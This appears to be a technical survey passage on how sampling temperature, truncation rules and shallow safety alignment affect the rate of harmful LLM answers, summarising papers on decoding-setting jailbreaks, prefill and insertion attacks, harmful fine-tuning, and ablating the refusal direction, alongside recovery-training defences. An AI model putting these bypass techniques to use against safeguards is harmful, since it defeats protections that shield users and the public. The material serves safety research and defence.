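Raising the temperature moves the rate of harmful answers in every row towards 50%, and lowering it moves the rate away from 50%. A developer who lowers the temperature for safety will therefore get fewer harmful answers to requests the model usually refuses, but more to requests it usually answers.

With more than two tokens, the direction of the effect no longer shows whether the harmful mass is above one half. In the earlier toy example, a refusal has probability 0.4 and a million harmful texts share the other 0.6. If the harmful texts all start with the same word, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of a harmful answer from 60% to 69%. If they start with a thousand different words, each with probability 0.0006, the same change lowers the chance from 60% to 0.2%, because the refusal's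 first word is much more likely than any single harmful one.

Differentiating the harmful share H with respect to 1/T gives the general rule for a single choice of token:

rate of change of H = H × (1 − H) × (A_harmful − A_safe)

Here A_harmful is the average log-probability of the harmful tokens at temperature 1, weighted by how often they are sampled at the current temperature, and A_safe is the same average for the safe tokens. Lowering the temperature increases harm only if individual harmful tokens are, by this average, more likely than individual safe ones. So if harm becomes more common as the temperature rises, each harmful opening is probably unlikely, though together they may still hold most of the probability.

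A real model makes such a choice at every token and can change course later, so the formula describes only one step of an answer. Still, treating the outcome as a choice between two kinds of answer is a reasonable simplification. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, mapped 1,024 answers from Llama-2-13B by meaning. For most requests they tried, the unsafe answers formed compact clusters largely separate from the safe ones.

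### More samples, higher temperatures and larger top-p

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues found that varying decoding settings such as temperature was enough to substantially raise the rate of harmful answers from safety-trained open models, according to the summary in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. However, they took the best result over many settings, and every extra setting is also an extra sample. If a request has a 3% chance of a harmful answer under each of 50 settings, sampling one answer per setting will produce at least one harmful answer 78% of the time, even though the settings make no difference.

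Hajra and colleagues measured the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B on 100 requests from each of four benchmarks, varying the number of answers per request, the temperature and the top-p threshold one at a time. They kept the temperature at 1 and used no truncation when varying the number of answers, and sampled 64 answers per request when varying the temperature or top-p threshold. The attack success rate rose steadily with each of the three on all four benchmarks, so decoding settings affect the rate even when the number of answers is fixed.

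The top-p curve is the most direct evidence about the tail, because a token outside the top-p set can't appear. If a request produces harmful answers only at larger values of p, those answers require at least one token too unlikely to be in the smaller set.

Hajra and colleagues conclude that the failures lie in the long tail of the output distribution. That is a fair reading for requests that went from no harmful answers to some, but checking for at least one harmful answer in 64 can't reveal the opposite pattern, in which a higher temperature makes common harmful answers less common. When harm is rare, raising the probability of a harmful answer from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the chance of at least one in 64 from 6% to 47%. When harm is common, lowering that probability from 0.6 to 0.55 leaves the chance above 99.9%. The curves could therefore rise even if harmful answers became less common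 for some requests.

Newer models show the same upward trend. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* is mainly about a way to preserve refusals at high temperature, but it also reports results for ordinary sampling from seven models. The researchers took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and drew ten answers to each. They counted a prompt if at least one of the ten was a coherent answer that didn't refuse:

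| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

These rates don't measure harm, because an answer that doesn't refuse may still be harmless, and some of the prompts are harmless ones that the models refused by mistake. The table also includes only prompts whose greedy answer is a refusal, which makes a rise in the rates more likely.

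For single answers, the rise was often smaller than the two-token formula predicts. On JailbreakBench prompts, 3.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers at T = 1 were something other than a coherent refusal. From that rate, the formula predicts about 15% at T = 2, but the measured rate was 6.6%. One likely reason is that the researchers kept the model's default truncation, which can remove compliant openings entirely. Another is that 3.2% is an average over prompts, and if most of it came from a few prompts where refusing and complying were about equally likely, a higher temperature would hardly change it.

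### Top-k lets in unlikely openings when the model is confident

Truncation rules differ most when one token holds nearly all the probability, as the first word of a refusal often does. Suppose this word has probability 0.97 and four openings that lead to compliance have 0.015, 0.008, 0.004 and 0.003. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only the refusal word, because its probability alone exceeds 0.9. Top-k with k = 5 keeps all five, because it keeps a fixed number of tokens regardless of their probabilities.

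When probability is spread evenly over many tokens, the rules swap places, as in the earlier example with a thousand harmful openings.

The order of the steps matters as well. La Rosa points out that top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because temperature never changes their ranking. Top-p and min-p depend on the probabilities themselves, so they keep more tokens if the software applies a high temperature first. With the same five openings, the chance of a compliant one is:

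| Truncation rule | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 5 | 3% | 25% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9, after temperature | 0% | 18% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05, after temperature | 0% | 25% |
| Top-p or min-p before temperature | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, truncation leaves only the refusal token before the temperature is applied, so no temperature can bring the other tokens back. The inference program llama.cpp truncates before applying temperature by default. Two systems with the same model, temperature and top-p value can therefore have different harmful masses if they apply the two steps in different orders.

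Lin and colleagues used their jailbreak oracle, which searches for a harmful text above a likelihood threshold, to compare decoding rules on Llama 3.1 8B. Under the model's default settings, a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9, the search found a harmful answer to 24% of 128 requests. Under top-k, it found one for more than 90%, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. Their explanation is that top-p leaves little besides the refusal when the model is confident, while top-k always keeps alternatives.

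A user who samples normally would see much lower percentages than these. The search runs for up to ten minutes per request. For the first 20 tokens, it picks evenly among the permitted tokens that stay within the likelihood threshold, so it is as likely to try an opening with a probability of 0.003 as one with 0.97. Even under the default settings, plain sampling of the same number of tokens found harmful answers for only 11.7% of requests.

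Every token in a harmful answer found with k = 5 ranked fifth or better at its step. These answers were therefore near the top by token rank, but some of their tokens may still have been in the tail by probability. Kapoor and colleagues also found harmful openings built entirely from first- and second-ranked tokens.

For 30 of the 128 requests, Lin and colleagues found no harmful answer under the default settings but found one under the alternatives. They take this as support for Huang and colleagues' hypothesis that safety training may overfit to the default decoding settings. The evidence is weak. The default combines a low temperature with top-p, and both make unlikely openings rarer or impossible, so a model would look safer under the default even if its training had nothing to do with those settings. The search under the default settings also ran out of time on 69.5% of requests and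 finished without finding harm on only about 6%, so many of the apparently safe requests may have needed a longer search.

The discovery rate under top-k can also be low. Lin and colleagues tested a model trained with latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely while its internal activations are disturbed. The search found no harmful outputs under that model's default settings, and found them for 2.3% of requests with k = 5.

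### Cases where the settings matter less

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Changing the truncation settings p and k had no significant effect on the safety of two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, probably because these models often gave unsafe answers anyway. At its default settings, the 7-billion-parameter model gave safe responses only 35% of the time on a set of 60 harmful requests. If compliant openings are already among the likely tokens, removing unlikely tokens will leave them in place.

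Jiang and colleagues found that safety fell as the temperature rose. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of requests for which all five sampled responses were safe dropped from 30% to under 20% when they raised the temperature to 1.2. Part of such a drop can occur even if the average rate of harm doesn't increase. Near a temperature of zero, the five responses are almost identical, so they are usually all safe or all unsafe. At higher temperatures they vary more, so at least one of the five is more likely to be unsafe.

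Attack prompts can also make temperature less important. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 at temperature 0, and found in a separate check that the best ones still worked at temperature 1. These models are old, but the result fits the log-odds formula. At temperature 0, the most successful attack on GPT-4 drew a response on the forbidden topic for 94% of 32 harmful requests. For those requests, the harmful answer was already the greedy one, so the attack didn't need randomness.

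The pattern also depends on the attack used. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran three automated attacks on Llama-2-7B at several temperatures. They repeated each attack under different system prompts (instructions a developer places before the conversation) that were unrelated to safety.

For the LAA attack, the success rate without a special system prompt rose from 2% at T = 0 to 20% at T = 1. Success rates under the different system prompts ranged from 2% to 58% at T = 0 and drew closer together as the temperature rose. For AutoDAN, the rates started close together and moved apart. Park and colleagues found no clear trend for PAIR, but all its success rates were between 0% and 18%.

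The log-odds formula is consistent with both clear patterns. A higher temperature pulls all probabilities towards one half, which would bring LAA's success rates closer together. Greedy decoding, however, picks the likelier opening, however small its lead. If compliance has a probability of 1% under one system prompt and 40% under another, the model refuses under both at T = 0, and the difference appears only with sampling. That could explain the AutoDAN pattern, although Park and colleagues suggest instead that randomness weakens the attack's control over the answer. The main comparisons used only 50 requests, so one request changes a success rate by two percentage points.

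### Harmful answers and incoherent ones

A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that would make no sense at a given point, and a high temperature raises their share as well. Suppose that refusing has probability 0.94 and complying 0.05, and that 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. Without truncation, the first token is:

| Temperature | Refusal | Compliance | Nonsense |
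|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 1.3 | 68% | 7.1% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 34% | 4.8% | 61% |
| 2.0 | 4.1% | 0.9% | 95% |

As temperature rises, compliance keeps becoming more likely relative to refusal, as in the two-token case, but its total probability rises and then falls. A drop in the harm rate at high temperature therefore doesn't by itself show that harmful answers were in the high-probability centre.

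The choice of judge can reverse the trend. In this example, the success rate at T = 2 would be 96% if the judge counts any answer without a refusal as a success, but at most 0.9% if it requires usable harmful content.

Real models can break down at lower temperatures than this. La Rosa tested thirteen open models without truncation on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy, and the other seven lost at most 10. In those six, the share of outputs that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but the models didn't choose wrong answers more often. In a checked sample of Llama-3.1-8B's cut-off outputs at T = 1.3, all were degenerate text.

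In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, an automatic detector flagged 70.5% of the same model's outputs as degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2 when Llama-3.1-8B used its default top-p truncation. The researchers switched this model to another truncation rule and excluded degenerate text from their counts for all seven models, so incoherent text doesn't explain the rise in the table above. For prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the answers sampled at T = 2 were harmful. Most of the risk from high temperature therefore seems to come from models answering prompts they would otherwise refuse, and little from harmless answers turning harmful.

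At high temperature, truncation can reduce harm by removing the unlikely openings that lead to compliance, but it also removes the nonsense that would otherwise spoil a harmful answer. In La Rosa's tests, some models broke down at T = 1.3, and the best truncation rule restored their accuracy to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. The same rule would presumably help harmful answers stay coherent.

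*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that full compliance with harmful requests was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature tested, T = 1. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures from 0 to 1 and without truncation. Each model answered each request five times at each temperature, and a judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The labels became less consistent at higher temperature, though. The share of requests whose five answers didn't all get the same label rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1. Greedy answers (T = 0) should all be the same, so some of this variation comes from the hardware and the judge.

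Larsen suggests that answers at T = 1 may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request. That is possible, but most of La Rosa's models still worked well at that temperature. Another explanation follows from the log-odds formula. Copyright-related requests made up only about an eighth of the set, but models complied fully with 45.9% of them, and they probably account for most of the full compliance. For many of these requests, compliance may have been more likely than refusal, in which case a higher temperature would make it less common. Measuring compliance at each temperature for the copyright requests alone, with incoherent answers counted separately, would help distinguish the two explanations.

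## Why the first few words decide most of the risk

Temperature and truncation apply to every token, but they matter most at the start of an answer, where the model begins either to refuse or to comply. To see how much depends on that choice, group the possible answers by their opening, meaning their first few tokens. Every answer has exactly one opening, so the harmful mass is

P(harm) = sum over openings of P(opening) × P(harm | opening)

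where P(harm | opening) is the share of harmful answers among those that begin that way. Suppose a model has only two kinds of opening:

| Opening | Probability of the opening | Share of harmful answers after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Compliance | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

Harmful answers to this prompt have a total probability of about 0.019, so they are in the tail. But after a compliant opening, nine answers in ten are harmful, so harm is then at the centre of the distribution. The model produces that opening only 2% of the time, yet it accounts for about 95% of the total probability of a harmful answer.

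Two developers could each cut the 0.018 to 0.0018. One makes the compliant opening ten times rarer. The other keeps the opening as likely as before but trains the model to back out, so that only 9% of the answers that start compliantly end up harmful. Sampling ordinary answers can't distinguish the two models, but they differ when something other than the model's own probabilities picks the opening. If an attacker writes the first words, for example, the model with the rarer opening gives a harmful answer 90% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that backs out.

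### Refusals begin alike

Grouping answers this way helps only if the opening predicts the rest, which it does for refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two safety-trained models on the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

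Newer models show the same pattern. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The large majority of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals began with the token "I", while almost none of its compliant answers did. Those most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%). For Qwen3-8B, "I" and "As" distinguished refusals in the same way. The first token is therefore usually enough to tell a refusal from a compliant answer.

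### A base model needs only the start of a refusal

Qi and colleagues introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes a model's behaviour mainly over its first few output tokens. Their most telling experiment used base models, which had received no safety training at all. They wrote the first words of a refusal for the model, let it continue, and had GPT-4 judge the result. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on HEx-PHI:

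| Base model | No fixed opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

With no fixed opening, the safety-trained versions of the two models gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the instructions. Even before safety training, the models rarely gave harmful answers after a refusal opening, presumably because people who start by refusing rarely go on to help in ordinary text. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect just by making refusal openings likely.

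To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models one token at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL at position k = sum over tokens v of p(v) × log[p(v) / b(v)]

Here p(v) is the safety-trained model's probability that token v comes next, and b(v) is the base model's. Suppose only two tokens are possible at each position. If training raises the probability of a refusal word from 0.05 to 0.97, the divergence is about 2.8. If it raises the probability of a later word from 0.60 to 0.65, the divergence is about 0.005, which is about 500 times smaller.

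The comparison used harmful answers to the 330 instructions, written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts the next word much as the base model would.

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model gives the first token of a harmful answer probability 0, but gives the rest of the answer probability 1 once that token is in place. The whole answer has probability 0, so the model looks perfectly safe, but if the first token is supplied, the model is certain to complete the answer.

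### What happens when someone else starts the answer

Real models are less extreme than that. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first tokens of each harmful answer and let it write the rest. The share of harmful results rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty, averaged over three runs.

These percentages estimate the share of harmful answers after an opening that the model would hardly ever write, so they don't estimate harmful mass. If such an opening has a probability of one in a million, a 57% rate after it adds less than one in a million to the total. The rate also levels off well below 100%. The safety-trained model still gave no harmful answer about four times in ten, so either the later tokens keep some protection or the model sometimes fails to continue in a way the judge counts as harmful.

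*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) repeated this kind of test on recent models and found them all vulnerable, including some that largely resisted plain requests. For most models, the success rate was nearly perfect when testers could try every available opening for the answer. Each request therefore had many chances to succeed, so this rate overstates the rate for any one opening.

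The reverse experiment holds the opening in place while fine-tuning (further training on new examples) changes the rest. Qi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps, and the largest changes were again at the first few tokens. They then added a penalty that kept the first five tokens close to the original model's predictions and left the later ones much freer. The final rate was 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% with the penalty. For Gemma, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. The later tokens may well have become more harmful in both models, but with the penalty the models seldom reached them. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies a similar constraint to particular tokens instead of positions, choosing those whose probability differs most between the safety-trained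 and the base model.

A third kind of evidence comes from steering a model while it writes. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes a method that mixes next-token scores from different models to transfer safety from one to another. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering the first six tokens produced most of the safety gain, and steering up to twenty added little.

The same paper also reports the effect of starting the model's answers with the opening words of a refusal. A judge rated 99.0% of answers to one set of harmful requests as safe, but the refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts rose from 10% to 29%. The right opening depends on the request, so safety training has to teach the model when to refuse as well as how to refuse.

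### Why training leaves the later tokens alone

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example answers don't naturally write a refusal that begins halfway through a set of harmful instructions. In reinforcement learning, where a model gets rewards or penalties for answers it has sampled itself, a model that already opens with refusals almost never samples a harmful start, so it gets almost no penalty for what it would write next. In the example above, only 2% of samples reach the compliant branch, and that share falls as the training works better.

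Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that the later tokens would change little even if the training examples contained long refusals. "Autoregressive" means that the model predicts each token from those before it, and autoregressive consistency is its tendency to continue in the way the text has begun. In their formal definition, a base model has this property on a set of texts if, for each text y and any small number ε, there is a position t* after which

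p(next token of y | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ) > 1 − ε for every t > t*

Once the text so far contains enough of a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model assigns a probability close to 1 to the next word of that response.

Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to make to each parameter. When a model learns from an example answer, the gradient's push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, the push is 0.95. If it gives "fulfill" a probability of 0.99 after "I cannot", the push is only 0.01, so the model learns almost nothing from that word.

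Lyu and colleagues prove a general version. Their proposition states that at every position after t*, the gradient of the next-token probabilities satisfies

‖∇p(· | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ)‖ < C × √(2ε)

where ∇ takes the derivative with respect to the model's parameters θ, ‖ ‖ measures its overall size, and C is an upper limit on how fast the scores respond to the parameters. In words, the more certain the base model is about the next token, the less a small change in its parameters can alter its prediction. With ε = 0.02 the limit is 0.2 × C, and with ε = 0.0002 it is 0.02 × C.

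The proof uses the formula that converts scores to probabilities. The derivative of a token's probability p with respect to its own score is p × (1 − p), and with respect to another token's score it is minus the product of the two tokens' probabilities. All of these derivatives are close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability.

A second proposition extends the result to the training objective, so the largest contributions to the gradient come from positions up to t*. This holds both for learning from example refusals and for learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A theorem extends this from one training step to many, because each step leaves the later tokens nearly as certain as before. The theorem requires the step size to shrink as the number of steps grows, which limits how far the parameters can move in total. It therefore explains why modest training is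 shallow, but doesn't rule out much longer training affecting the later tokens.

The evidence also only partly supports the assumption that later tokens are nearly certain. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. It rose sharply after the first few tokens, then settled around 0.5. At that probability, the push on a later token is still 0.5, about half the push on a first token with probability 0.05.

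Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings mean the same thing. The argument may still hold if the training refusals use those wordings about as often as the base model would, because the pushes towards different wordings would then cancel out on average.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the model is sure of its next word. Let hₜ be the expected harm of an answer given its first t tokens. Young considers training that reduces expected harm while keeping the model close to its base version, and shows that the contribution of position t to the harm gradient is

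average over earlier tokens of Cov(hₜ, ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, hₜ doesn't vary and the covariance is zero. Beyond what Young calls the harm horizon, harm no longer depends on the remaining tokens, so those positions get no signal from the harm term.

Few real answers have an exact horizon, because a model can start to comply and then stop. But Young also shows that the variance of harm splits into one part for each position, and that positions that contribute little variance have small gradients. In the two-opening example, the choice of opening accounts for about 85% of the variance and the later tokens for the rest.

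Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, likewise trace the pattern to a training signal that weakens as the answer goes on. The theories differ in their assumptions, but all imply that more of the usual training is an inefficient way to change what a model writes after a harmful opening.

### Training on recoveries

The obvious remedy is to train the model on refusals that come after a harmful answer has begun, since it would otherwise never see them. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples that end in a refusal. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on these, mixed with harmless questions and the model's own earlier answers to them.

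For answers started with five tokens, the share of harmful results fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and for those started with forty, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. As intended, the model also diverged more from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers. On a test of general helpfulness, its win rate against a reference model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The training also helped against attacks that don't supply the opening words. Huang and colleagues' attack, which varies the decoding settings, succeeded on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests before the training and 11.3% after it. On the requests Huang and colleagues had used, success fell from 84.3% to 1.0%. This fits the decomposition, since unusual settings still sometimes produce a compliant opening, but that opening leads to harm less reliably than before. Prompts optimised against the model remained more successful, at 18.4%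 on HEx-PHI.

Young's theory gives a reason why this kind of training reaches the later tokens. Suppose that, after a harmful start, a penalty applies whenever the model fails to write a recovery token such as "Sorry". Beyond the harm horizon, the best trade-off between this penalty and staying close to the base model is

log-odds of recovery after training = log-odds in the base model + β

where β is the strength of the penalty at that position. With β = 5, a 1% chance of recovering becomes 60%. A recovery token doesn't guarantee a recovery, of course, since a model can write "Sorry" and carry on.

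Lyu and colleagues found that the protection depends on where the harmful text appears. They let a refusal run to a random point, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer, and had the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B both went on to produce harmful content more than 75% of the time, even though each answer had begun as a proper refusal. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further in three ways and measured the percentage of harmful results, averaged over three runs:

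| Further training | Harmful start, 25 tokens | Harmful start, 100 tokens | Harmful insertion, 25 tokens | Harmful insertion, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful starts | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from harmful insertions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on a larger number of plain refusals left the model highly vulnerable, as the theory predicts. Training on harmful starts protected it best against harmful starts and only partly against insertions. The protection against starts weakened as they got longer. The training used 50-token pieces, and the model failed more than five times as often at 100 tokens as at 25.

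The insertion results show that a model tends to continue whatever kind of text it is in the middle of, wherever that text began. In ordinary use, the first words matter most because that is where the model's own samples split into refusals and compliant answers. A model can begin with a refusal and switch to instructions halfway through, but it would rarely do so on its own.

Safety training has less effect on the next word after a harmful start, but the model still has information about harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer can bring back the refusal. At that marker, the model's internal activations separate harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer.

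### Spreading the change, or moving the decision

Two 2026 papers report changes well beyond the first few tokens. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They reward a model for identifying the danger in its reasoning, keeping the reasoning and answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and giving a useful answer. The trained models' divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the output on safety data and stayed low on general questions.

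For a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters, the share of safe answers to a set of jailbreak prompts also rose, from 53.2% to 98.4%. A score for the safety of the model's reasoning rose from 24.6% to 77.9%. But the model also refused more harmless prompts that look suspicious, with the refusal rate rising from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this rate to 22.3%, while 95.6% of the answers to jailbreak prompts were still safe.

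However, a high divergence along the whole output doesn't prove that the protection is deep. The training teaches the model to assess the request, name the danger and then refuse, and this new style of reasoning changes the predictions at every token whether or not it makes them safer. The attacks that Sun and colleagues report on, such as GCG, PAIR and TAP, change the prompt, so they test whether the model starts a safe response but not how well it would recover after starting a harmful one.

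Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short span decides the answer and try to control that span. Their model first writes a line about the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when the decision matches the known nature of the conversation. On five benchmarks of multi-message attacks, this raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Prompting the models to use the same format without the training gave only 66.3% and 71.8%. Refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test for Llama.

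Ma and colleagues report that the effect of training on the next-token probabilities is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The measurement is weaker than it sounds. They compared the models on the original model's plain replies, which contain no assessment or decision, and marked where the decision usually falls in the trained model's own output. Their interventions are better evidence, and they made three on harmful requests:

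- They replaced the decision. Forcing "refuse" made even the untrained models perfectly safe, whereas Qi and colleagues' base models still gave some harmful answers after a refusal opening. Forcing "comply" made the untrained models much less safe, while the trained ones stayed far safer.
- They forced "refuse" and then started a harmful reply anyway. A handful of tokens was enough to remove most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama lost its safety gradually, but the trained Qwen3 did little better than the untrained one as the harmful start grew longer.
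- They sampled twelve answers to each of 104 requests under varied decoding settings. The untrained Llama occasionally switched to "comply", and about two-thirds of those answers were harmful, against almost none of the answers that kept to "refuse". The trained models almost never switched.

The training lowered harm and moved the decision point from the first words of the reply to a line before it. It also made Llama's replies themselves more robust. For Qwen3, it mostly made the decision safer, and a harmful reply that was well under way was nearly as likely to continue as before training.

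The two-thirds figure for the untrained Llama is also a useful check on the started-answer experiments, in which a researcher writes an opening that the model might never choose. The untrained Llama made the unlikely choice by itself, and harm was still the most common result.

### Unlikely openings, likely continuations

When a safety-trained model gets a plain request for something harmful, harmful outputs are in the tail mostly because the model is unlikely to open by complying. After a compliant opening, the harmful text that follows is mostly high-probability. This isn't true of every model. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that Mistral-7B gives about a fifth of the probability to harmful openings made entirely of first- and second-ranked tokens, so even the opening was fairly likely.

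Truncation can therefore reduce the risk at the start of an answer but increase it later. At the first token in the two-opening example, min-p with a fraction of 0.05 discards any token with a probability below 0.049, including a compliant opening with probability 0.02. Suppose instead that sampling runs without truncation and the model picks that opening. If it then has a 0.5% chance of starting a refusal at each of the next 100 tokens, it has about a 39% chance of refusing at some point in them. If min-p applies from the second token on, and the most likely token always has a probability of at least 0.2, it always discards the token that would start the refusal.

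## What the refusal direction and adversarial prompts do to the distribution

A safety-trained model rarely begins to comply with a harmful request, so researchers learn little from its sampled answers about what it would write if it did. They can make compliance common without writing the first words themselves, either by altering the model's internal activations or by searching for a prompt that makes a refusal unlikely. But both methods also change the distribution whose tail they want to study.

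### A direction that controls refusal

For each token, a model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which its layers update in turn. The list works like the coordinates of a point. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for a direction in this space that controls whether a model refuses, using 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

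They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins. At a given layer and token position, the difference-in-means vector is

r = μ − ν

where μ is the average activation over the harmful instructions and ν the average over the harmless ones. Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, which has the same direction and length 1. To remove the direction from an activation x, the researchers subtract the part of x that lies along it:

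x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ · x is a number that measures how far x extends along the direction r̂. The change applies at every layer and to every token, including those in the answer.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0), so removing the direction sets the first number to zero. A harmful prompt at (6, 3) moves to (0, 3), and a harmless one at (1, 4) moves to (0, 4). The harmful prompt moves six times as far, which may explain why removing the direction can disable refusals but leave most answers to harmless prompts unchanged.

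Each layer and position gives a different candidate for r. To compare them quickly, Arditi and colleagues used a refusal metric that needs no generated text. It adds up the probabilities of the first tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "I" for Llama-3, and turns the total P into log-odds:

refusal metric = log[P / (1 − P)]

A value of zero means a refusal opening has a probability of one half. The researchers picked the candidate vector whose removal lowered the metric most on a separate set of harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless instructions. Removing it had to leave the first-token probabilities on harmless instructions nearly unchanged, with an average KL divergence below 0.1. The vector also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where removing it might simply stop the model from writing the word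 "I".

### Before and after the removal

The harmful instructions in this selection set all had a refusal metric above zero. Removing the refusal direction lowered the average to between −4.2 and −14.4, depending on the model. For Llama-3-8B it was −9.7, which corresponds to about one answer in 17,000 opening with a refusal. These figures slightly overstate the method's effect, because the researchers chose the direction using the same instructions.

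They also generated full greedy answers to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. For Llama-3-8B, they compared the removal with fine-tuning on 243 harmful examples:

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Answers with a refusal phrase | Answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95% | 3% |
| Direction removed | 1% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on harmful examples | 0% | 92% |

If the greedy answer approximates the mode well, the mode changed from safe to harmful for more than 80% of requests.

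For some models, the effect of removing the refusal direction depends on the system prompt. On 159 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, the attack success rate for Llama-2-70B after the removal was 62.9% without a system prompt but 4.4% with the model's default one, which includes an instruction to answer safely. (Both figures allow one answer per request.) Qwen-7B's rate was above 74% with or without a system prompt, and giving it Llama-2's made little difference.

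Responses to harmless prompts changed much less. Scores on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by under one point on average, but scores on TruthfulQA, which covers conspiracies, stereotypes and other misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The condition on KL divergence also allows larger changes than it may seem to, since changing one token's probability from 80% to 60% produces a divergence of about 0.1.

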